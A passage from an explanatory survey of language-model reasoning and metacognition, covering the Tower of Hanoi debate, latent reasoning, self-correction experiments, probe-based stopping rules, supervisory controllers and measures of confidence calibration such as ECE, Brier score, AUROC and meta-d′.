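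The errors were also inconsistent. Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks, but made an error before move 50 with twelve. It solved the 31-move, five-disk tower almost every time, yet failed an 11-move puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the river puzzle may be rarer in the training data.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment was at fault. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the scoring counted the models as having failed. This is a serious mistake, but it doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, where a solution exists.

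Lawsen also argued that the lists of moves were too long. At about ten tokens per move, a complete solution takes

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ᴺ − 1)

A twelve-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens, and a thirteen-disk solution needs about 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But most models failed before nine disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If models did stop because they judged the answer too long, they were exercising metacognitive control based on a poor estimate of their own limits. The remark could equally imitate how people abbreviate a long list.

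When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi moves for 15 disks, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate, and the standard program is a common textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. The test shows that these models can state the procedure. This is compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' test with the algorithm in the prompt, which suggests that they can't reliably carry it out move by move.

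A small error rate could account for much of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.7 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve 91 per cent of five-disk towers, 46 per cent of eight-disk towers and 5 per cent of ten-disk towers. Lawsen objects that people who argue this way assume models can't recognise their limitations and adapt to them, but the evidence is that models cut long answers short, which doesn't show that they correct wrong moves. A more serious problem is that a constant error rate can't explain why Claude failed sooner with twelve disks than with ten, or why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

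The number of moves a puzzle requires is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a long solution, but each move follows from a simple rule. In a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the length of the solution grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but there are many possible moves at each step. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats the growth in solution length as one of three properties that limit what a model can learn, along with the number of available moves and whether each move depends only on a small part of the puzzle.

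Later models still have difficulty with long procedures. Guo and colleagues' log of 2,048 operations is a similar test, because each answer depends on following many changes in order. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each failed more than half of the questions, although an output limit caused some of Claude's failures. Nobody has shown that these models would fail at the sizes where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and a model that can run its own code can avoid the problem by writing the program Lawsen asked for. The Apple results are therefore better evidence of how reliably early-2025 models could carry out a procedure in text than of a permanent limit on machine reasoning.

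### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can also reason without writing words. Every language model does this to some extent within a forward pass, as Claude did when it identified the animal that spins webs as a spider. Researchers have tried to extend this hidden reasoning beyond the fixed number of layers, an approach they call latent reasoning.

Extra tokens alone do not give a model the benefit of a chain of thought. In an experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model had to write a row of dots as long as a chain of thought before it answered, and it did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they contained no intermediate results to feed back into the first layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps did not grow.

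One method of latent reasoning skips the sampling step and uses the final vector at the last position as the next input, in place of a token's vector. An ordinary model has to learn to use such inputs, because its first layer received only the vectors of real tokens during its original training. Another method passes the activations through the same group of layers several times before the model produces a token. Both methods return an intermediate result to an earlier point in the network, which the cups problem requires.

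A vector can carry much more information than a single token. A network could keep several possible positions of the ball in one vector, with a weight for each, whereas a written step has to name one. But choosing a token discards small errors in the vector that produced it, so "position 4" is exactly the same input every time. If the software feeds the vector back instead, errors could build up from one step to the next.

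Latent reasoning would also be harder to inspect. Anyone can read a chain of thought and compare it with the answer, although it may be incomplete or misleading. To follow reasoning in vectors, researchers would need probes or a method like the Jacobian lens, which can identify only concepts that fit in a single token.

A model that has written out its reasoning can explain its answer by reading the text, as an outsider could. If it reasoned in vectors instead, there would be no text to read, and an accurate explanation would have to come from the model's internal states or from a good guess. Self-reports would then be a better test of introspection, but to check them, researchers would first have to find out what the hidden reasoning was.

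## How models check, correct and stop their own reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can also review it. Doing this well takes monitoring, to detect a possible mistake and locate it, and control, to choose a remedy and decide whether to continue or stop. The model can fail at any of these steps.

### One correction, step by step

A problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination can illustrate all four. The number 2025 has 15 divisors. If someone picks a random subset of them, how likely is it that their least common multiple is 2025? Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the subset must include a multiple of 81 and a multiple of 25. The required answer is m + n, where m/n is the probability in its lowest terms. Suppose a model writes:

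1. There are 32,768 subsets. Of these, 4,096 have no multiple of 81 and 1,024 have no multiple of 25. That leaves 27,648, so the probability is 27/32 and the answer is 59.
2. Wait, some subsets have neither, and I subtracted those twice.
3. There are 256 of them, so the total should be 27,904.
4. The probability is 109/128 and the answer is 237.

In the second line, the model detects a problem and locates it in the subtraction. In the third, it fixes the problem by adding 256, which takes less work than starting again. After the fourth, it stops with the correct answer.

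Writing "wait" doesn't guarantee that a model will check or correct its reasoning, or stop when it should. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reproduces parts of a real model's reasoning on the same problem. The model reached 237, rechecked it and got 237 again, then carried on until it ran out of tokens. On another problem from the same examination, it wrote, "Maybe the answer is 279, but I need to verify." The answer was 279, but the model again ran out of tokens.

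A check that confirms an answer may still be worthwhile, because its result isn't known beforehand. The check's value depends on whether it would have changed a wrong answer. Researchers can test this by comparing accuracy before and after a review, or by planting errors.

### Early attempts at self-correction

In 2023, several teams reported that models did better after criticising and revising their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether these gains came from the models' own corrections. They studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without feedback from people, tools or other models. Two of the earlier methods, Reflexion and RCI, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that method, a model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice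 test even replacing its wrong answers with random guesses would raise its score.

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. They ran this with and without the answer key:

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
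| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Revision is risky for a model that is usually right. If a is its initial accuracy, s the share of right answers it spoils and f the share of wrong answers it fixes, then

new accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Self-correction raises a model's accuracy only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes and s is the share of right answers it spoils. At GPT-4's initial accuracy of 95.5 per cent, f would have to be more than 21 times s.

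The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 91.5 to 88 per cent after one round when it was told to report any serious problems, but only to 91 per cent when it was just told to verify the answer and explain. Some of the drop may come from the model treating a request for review as a hint that it was wrong. None of the prompts improved on the first answers.

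Other apparent gains had simpler explanations. When several copies of a model debated one another, they scored 83.0 per cent using nine answers, below the 88.2 per cent from a majority vote among nine independent answers. Self-Refine, another method from 2023, had improved results on a constrained writing task, but its review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the initial score rose to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

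### Finding an error and fixing it

The results with the answer key also show how often a model can fix an answer when it is told only that the answer is wrong, not where the mistake is or how to correct it. Judging by its scores, GPT-4 fixed 4 of its 9 wrong answers on the maths problems, 7 of 36 on the common-sense questions, and 10 of 51 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A model can rework a sum from the information in the question, but if it doesn't know a fact and can't look it up, reconsidering the question may not help.

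Which remedy will work depends on whether the model can locate its error. In the divisor problem, adding 256 is enough only if the model knows that the error is in the subtraction. Otherwise, it would have to start again, and might repeat the mistake.

Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, looked for internal signals that could help locate errors. For each reasoning step, they computed measures such as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They compared these measures with another model's ratings of whether the step was correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, the measures tracked the ratings on school maths problems, but the relationship weakened considerably as the problems got harder and mistakes became more likely. The ratings could be wrong, since no person checked each step.

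### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error that it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 non-reasoning models on the same errors, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. One model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the claim was inserted into its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

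Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in model's reply) / P(right answer | error in user's message)

A model's blind spot is 0 if it recovers from errors in its own reply as often as from errors in a user's message, and 1 if it never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average across the 14 models was 64.5 per cent, on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. The models could correct the same errors in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these gaps.

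It is less clear that models treat the errors differently because the errors appear as their own. When the error is in the user's message, the model also starts a new turn, whereas when the error is in its own reply, it continues that reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these factors. The models also hadn't made the planted errors. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The 64.5 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models in ordinary use overlook mistakes they could fix.

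Adding the word "Wait" after an error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui added the word every time, so it can't have been a sign that the model had detected an error. Tsui suggests that models learn from their training text that such words tend to be followed by re-evaluation. In two smaller models, Tsui also increased correction by shifting the activations away from their usual state when an error is in the model's own reply and towards their usual state when the error is in a user's message. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so the two interventions seem to work through different mechanisms.

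Other evidence suggests that the blind spot is far from absolute. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' chains of thought. A range of open-weights models, including some without training in long reasoning, often corrected them. One possible reason for the difference is that a model has more left to write after an error partway through a chain of thought than after one in a finished answer, and so has more chances to notice it.

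### What reinforcement learning has changed

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer should teach a model to recover from its mistakes. Tsui found that reasoning models had only a small blind spot for their own errors, and some recovered from them more often than from a user's errors. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after only 4.5 per cent of the errors planted in its reply, compared with 89.4 per cent with reasoning on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the figure to 79.3 per cent, so the model already had most of the ability to recover in that mode.

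The training data may explain why models didn't use it. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hold on" in the example answers that developers use for post-training. The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Few of the examples were mathematical, but the model improved on mathematics, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of correction. The result also shows that a model can learn the habit by imitating another model that learned it through reinforcement learning.

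Some of the checks have an identifiable mechanism. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's R1 method to train a model on CountDown, a game about combining numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the model from verifying its answers, so it had been doing more than producing the wording of a check. These heads draw on earlier tokens, and the model may check its answer by comparing a written result with the target, which would be a check on the text rather than on the model's internal states.

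These results don't directly overturn Huang and colleagues' finding. Every item in Tsui's main test contains an error, so the test can't measure how often a model would change a right answer to a wrong one. Reflection can also entrench a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe research in which reasoning models repeated and reinforced false claims while reflecting on them.

### Hidden signals of a correct answer

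If a model's activations indicate that it has reached the right answer, the model could use that information to decide when to stop reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for such a signal in six open-weights reasoning models. They split each chain of thought where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" introduced a new attempt, and another model labelled the answer at the end of each attempt right or wrong. The researchers then trained a probe to predict that label from the last-layer activations at the end of the attempt.

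The probes distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUC scores from roughly 0.7 to over 0.9. AUC is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the probes did not always transfer to other subjects. For one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on mathematics but only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it had not found a general signal of being right.

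Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to stop that model as soon as the estimated chance of a right answer passed a threshold. On the MATH-500 problems, a threshold of 0.85 cut token use by about 24 per cent and lowered accuracy from 88.6 to 88.2 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 cut token use by 19 per cent without reducing accuracy. To test whether stopping earlier without the probe would work as well, they compared it with a rule that stopped the model after a fixed number of attempts. With similar token use, accuracy was 87.4 per cent with the probe and about 82.5 per cent with the fixed rule.

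The probe might be using cues such as how easy the problem is, or whether the model has already reached the same answer several times, so its success doesn't show that the model judges its own answers. Even if the model represents correctness, it evidently doesn't fully use that representation to decide when to stop.

### Overthinking and when to stop

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after it has what it needs to answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, in five reasoning models, 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens came after the model would first have given its final answer if stopped. This calculation relies on hindsight, because nobody knows during the reasoning whether the answer will change. The final answer may also be wrong.

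A practical rule for stopping a model's reasoning cannot rely on hindsight. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes two such rules. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops when consecutive answers agree. DEER prompts for an answer when the model writes words such as "Wait", and stops if the model's probabilities strongly favour one answer. Both could stop at a wrong answer, because a model can repeat a mistake or make it with high confidence. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when wrong, and become more overconfident the longer they reason.

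A stopping rule doesn't need to assess whether an answer is correct. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a probe to detect when a model has reached the answer it will eventually give, whether or not that answer is right. Stopping at that point saves tokens, but even a perfect probe wouldn't correct any mistakes.

On some questions, most of the written reasoning seems unnecessary. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to stop DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, once the probe was 95 per cent confident of an answer. This kept 97 per cent of the model's usual performance and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. In one example, the probe could identify the model's answer from the first step, although the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question. In another, about the output of some Python code, the probe's confidence followed the written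 reasoning.

### Adding a separate controller

Some researchers use a second model to control the reasoning. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with four billion parameters to supervise a reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. The controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far. At the ends of paragraphs, it either lets the model continue or adds a short instruction to the text telling the model to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish.

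The controller learns by reinforcement learning from complete attempts at a problem. A wrong answer earns −1, and a right answer earns

reward = 1 + 0.5 × (L(max) − L) / (L(max) − L(min))

Here L is the number of tokens the reasoning model wrote, and L(max) and L(min) are the longest and shortest lengths among the correct attempts at the same problem. Short attempts earn a bonus only if they are correct, so the controller is not rewarded for cutting off reasoning that would have succeeded. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus, accuracy on one set of competition problems fell to 59 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent with no controller.

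In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to plan, check and stop the work of a larger one. Before the larger model starts, the small model lists the problem's known facts, goal and constraints, and rates its difficulty. This determines the reasoning strategy and a limit on the number of steps. During the reasoning, a program counts words associated with calculation, such as "let" and "assume", and words associated with a change of approach, such as "wait". If either kind becomes too frequent, or too long has passed since the last check, the small model looks for errors. If it finds one, the program inserts its advice into the larger model's reasoning. At the step limit, the program inserts a statement that the reasoning is finished, and the larger model has to answer.

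Both systems reduced the number of tokens, usually with a gain in accuracy. The table gives averages across each study's main benchmarks, using the version of Meta-R1 with a three-billion-parameter supervisor:

| System and reasoning model | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Tokens saved | Most accurate rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCtrl, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% | TH2T: 54.5%, saving 33% |
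| MetaCtrl, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% | TH2T: 61.3%, saving 36% |
| MetaCtrl, Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% | ASAG: 74.0%, saving 27% |
| Meta-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 84.0% | 87.0% | 31% | DEER: 84.9%, saving 18% |
| Meta-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.4% | 89.5% | 24% | Soft Thinking: 89.2%, saving 22% |

The token savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. The 2024 mathematics examination in both sets of benchmarks has only 30 problems, so MetaCtrl's rise there from 50 to 56.7 per cent with the 7B model amounts to two more correct answers. Without a controller, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 94.5 per cent on MATH-500 in Dong and colleagues' tests but 87.2 per cent in Wen and colleagues'. This gap is larger than either system's gain with that model, so the test setup can affect accuracy more than the controller does.

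### Metacognition or a better stopping rule

MetaCtrl can let a model's reasoning continue, shorten it or end it, but it has no action for reporting or repairing an error. It may still improve accuracy, because a model that stops sooner has less chance to abandon a right answer or run out of tokens. With Qwen3-14B, ASAG, which only decides when to stop, matched MetaCtrl's accuracy but saved half as many tokens.

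The controller adapts to the problem. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it chose "continue" 77 per cent of the time and "stop" 5 per cent, compared with 66 and 15 per cent on the easiest. Before training, it nearly always prompted the model to be more concise, even on the hardest problems. Larger general-purpose models were worse controllers. When GPT-5.6 Luna controlled the 7B model, it saved more tokens than MetaCtrl, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.2 to 76.4 per cent. Good control therefore requires learning when further reasoning will help, which is a form of monitoring, even though MetaCtrl's only input is the written text.

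Meta-R1 comes closer to the full loop because it looks for specific errors and suggests remedies. Dong and colleagues removed each stage in turn to measure its contribution with the 14B model and the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor:

| Version | School maths: accuracy, tokens | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No Meta-R1 | 94.2%, 2,129 | 93.5%, 3,844 |
| Full Meta-R1 | 95.9%, 691 | 94.5%, 2,903 |
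| Without planning | 95.7%, 983 | 94.2%, 3,307 |
| Without error checks | 94.5%, 650 | 93.8%, 2,770 |
| Without the step limit | 95.8%, 971 | 94.4%, 3,096 |

Without the error checks, Meta-R1 kept all of its token savings but lost most of its accuracy gain. The savings therefore come from planning and stopping, while the checks seem to correct some mistakes using a few more tokens. The effect on accuracy is modest, at 1.4 percentage points on the school problems and 0.7 on MATH-500.

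Whether this counts as metacognition depends on whether one treats the two models as a single system. Together they resemble Nelson and Narens's meta-level and object-level, but the reasoning model doesn't monitor itself. Both supervisors also work from text that any outsider could read, so neither has privileged access. Zhang and colleagues' probe does use internal information, but the researchers built the probe and chose the threshold. Stronger evidence would come from a model that used its own internal signal to find and repair planted errors, left correct answers unchanged, and did both better than a supervisor given only the text and the same number of tokens.

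## How to measure whether confidence tracks correctness

Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity are separate properties. When a calibrated model gives its confidence as 80 per cent, it is right 80 per cent of the time. A sensitive model gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. To measure either property, researchers must first decide what counts as the model's confidence.

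### Five sources of a confidence score

The most direct source is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the letter it chose. For longer answers, researchers often average the log-probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score lower just for having more tokens:

average log-probability = (1/L) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

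L is the number of tokens. If the model gives "George" 90 per cent and then "Eliot" 99 per cent, the average log-probability is −0.058, equivalent to about 94 per cent per token. An answer beginning with "Mary", which the model gives only a few per cent, would score much lower, even though Mary Ann Evans is the same person. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore describes this score as a measure of fluency rather than a pure metacognitive signal.

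Researchers can also ask the model to rate its confidence, usually from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead uses ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. This works even when a developer doesn't release token probabilities. But the model samples this rating like any other text, and could be imitating how confident people sound when they give such an answer.

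A third method is to ask the same question repeatedly. If 17 of 20 samples name George Eliot, the confidence in that answer is 85 per cent. This measures how stable the answer is, and it depends on the temperature, because nearly all samples agree at very low temperatures. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. As *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out, the samples share the same knowledge and prompt, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

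Another approach, P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct and read the probability of "yes". This gives a finer scale than a stated number, but the result can depend on whom the prompt credits with the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as theirs than when it came from the user. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) avoids this problem by asking the question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asking whether the model knows the answer.

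Finally, researchers can train a probe on the model's activations, using questions for which they know whether the model's answer was right. If h is the vector at the end of the question, a linear probe calculates

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The score measures the information about correctness in the activations, whether or not the model uses that information.

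These scores can disagree about the same answer. A model that can word a fact in several ways may give each wording a low probability, even though its samples all agree once the researcher compares them by meaning. It may also repeat a wrong answer in every sample but give it a low P(True), because it can check the finished answer against the question. Even a single method can give inconsistent results. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that rewording the request for confidence, while keeping the answer fixed, changed the score enough to alter decisions based on a threshold.

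### Calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right, then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. If c(i) is the confidence in answer i, and a(i) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

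Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c(i) − a(i))²

Lower is better for both. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Zhang and colleagues used to score their probes, measures only how well confidence ranks the answers. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible threshold. With ties counting as half, the area under it is

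AUROC = P(c(right) > c(wrong)) + ½ P(c(right) = c(wrong))

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A's stated confidence is always 70 per cent. Model B's is 90 per cent when its answer is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | \|0.7 − 0.7\| = 0 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.199 |
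| AUROC | 0.5, as every pair is a tie | 1, as all 2,100 pairs are in the right order |

A user can learn from Model A's confidence that three in ten answers are wrong, but not which ones. She can then decide whether that error rate is acceptable. If she has time to check 30 answers, she has to pick them at random and will find nine errors on average. If she checks Model B's 30 least confident answers, she will find all 30 errors. But if she trusted Model B's numbers and accepted everything above 75 per cent, she would accept every wrong answer.

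A record of Model B's past answers can be used to correct its confidence. The record would show that the model is right when it reports 90 per cent confidence and wrong when it reports 80 per cent. Relabelling these values as 100 and 0 would reduce both the ECE and the Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't make Model A's confidence more informative, because it only replaces one constant with another. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) fits this kind of correction using 5 per cent of a set of graded answers.

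Some real models resemble Model A. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2, so it contained almost no information about individual answers.

The two Brier scores are close because the measure combines calibration with sensitivity. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

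Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level departs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model A's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21. Model B's is 0.199 − 0.21 + 0.21, because its perfect resolution almost exactly offsets its poor calibration.

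ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a single bin covered 80 to 100 per cent, Model B's average confidence in it would be 87 per cent and its accuracy 70 per cent. Its ECE would be 0.17 instead of 0.31, with the same answers and ratings.

### Separating monitoring from skill

AUROC tends to rise with skill at the task, so a model can score higher without being better at monitoring itself. Psychologists handle this problem with signal detection theory. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies it to tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence comes from speech or writing.

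The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model an amount of evidence, x, on a single scale. The values of x for spoken sentences form a bell curve, and the values for written sentences form another with a higher mean and the same spread. The model answers "writing" when x is above a fixed criterion. The sensitivity measure d′, which Gong used for the n-back task, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Here a hit is a written sentence that the model calls "writing", and a false alarm is a spoken sentence that it calls "writing".

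Confidence comes from the same evidence x as the answer, and an ideal observer is more confident the farther x is from the criterion. d′ therefore limits how well confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. For an ideal observer with no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 1 gives 69 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66, while a d′ of 3 gives 93 per cent and 0.90. Both observers make full use of their evidence, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from skill at the task.

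Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. From the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers, researchers estimate the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. They then divide it by the actual d′:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75, so its confidence ratings lose some of the information behind its answers. A ratio of 1 means they lose none. Liu and colleagues explain that a ratio above 1 means confidence uses information that did not drive the answer. This could happen if a model detected an error after answering.

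Correcting for task skill can change how models compare. In Servajean and Servajean's tests, AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with d′ across models and tasks. When they compared two models on different tasks, the model with the higher AUROC had the lower M-ratio. But they note recent evidence that the M-ratio isn't fully independent of skill or of a general tendency towards high confidence.

The method fits open questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" poorly because they don't offer two fixed alternatives. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives and the model's confidence as the evidence. Cacioli did this in an earlier version of the paper but later rejected it because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness. This keeps their ratio close to 1 however well the model monitors itself. The remaining differences between models mainly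 reflected unequal spreads in the bell curves, which the theory assumes are equally wide.

Cacioli now uses a measure from information theory:

information ratio = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone sees the confidence score, and I is how much the score reduces that uncertainty. Model A gets 0 and Model B gets 1. The measure works with any type of question and doesn't assume normal distributions. However, it doesn't show how much of the available evidence a model used, so it can't fully replace the M-ratio. It also ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order as AUROC.

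### Rating scales and round numbers

Signal detection methods work best when a model uses many levels of confidence, but models tend to give a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of its ratings. This leaves only a few well-supported points for estimating the ROC curve.

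With a threshold between Model B's two confidence values, all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones count as high-confidence, so z, the conversion used to calculate d′, is infinite for both proportions. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (right and wrong answers at high and low confidence), which makes the difference between the two z values 4.6. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the difference would be 6.1, so the result depends partly on the number of questions.

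Dai and Wang also varied the rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71 and 83 per cent of each model's ratings were still multiples of five. When the lowest permitted rating was 60, ratings clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model's ratings were clearly outside the limits 21 per cent of the time. These results suggest that a model's rating reflects its habit of using certain numbers as well as its confidence.

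Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which gave every model a higher M-ratio than a scale from 0 to 100. Cacioli's objection seems to apply to this result, because Dai and Wang also define both d′ and meta-d′ in terms of confidence in right and wrong answers. The evidence from ECE depends on how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the shorter scale reduced ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each bin held about the same number of answers.

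Another option is to ask for a decision instead of a number. After each answer, Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asks models whether they want to keep or withdraw it, and calculates

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws all of them scores zero. This measure avoids the problem of round numbers, but a low score has two possible explanations. The model may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may tell them apart but set its threshold for withdrawing too high or too low.

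### Does the model know more than an outsider?

Even an AUROC of 1 doesn't establish self-knowledge. If all of Model B's errors were on history questions, anyone who knew that history was its weak subject could have given the same ratings. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that knows little history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that had learned only which subjects are difficult would wrongly predict that this model would fail on questions about Lincoln.

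One control is to compare questions of similar difficulty. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models reported more confidence about famous subjects than obscure ones. Among questions about obscure subjects, fame no longer predicted confidence. Whether the model had known the particular fact still predicted confidence, but explained only about 2 per cent of its variation.

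A stricter control is to have a second model predict the first model's errors, since the second model can respond to whatever makes a question difficult for models in general. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. A model can therefore beat another at judging its own answers without having self-knowledge. If both models had self-knowledge, each should predict its own correctness better than the other model does. When Xiao and colleagues removed the answers, the two models did about equally well and did not show this pattern.

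This comparison could still miss some self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus*. If two models have the same result on 80 of 100 questions, a predictor that tracks only the second model's correctness will also be right about the first model on those 80.

Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model answered questions correctly, using either its own activations or those of other models reading the same questions. They scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't train on these questions alone, because a probe could then have succeeded by predicting the opposite of the other model's result. Probes trained on the model's own activations did modestly better on factual questions but no better on mathematics.

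The test puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any signal it has about its own success is misleading on every question that only one of the models gets right. The size of the advantage may therefore overstate what a model's activations reveal about its own correctness. But the disadvantage doesn't always produce a gap, since none appeared in mathematics. Because the test uses probes, it shows that some information is present in the activations, not that the model can report it. To test whether it can, researchers would have to compare the model's stated confidence or P(True) with an outsider's prediction on the same questions.

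## How well current models judge their own answers

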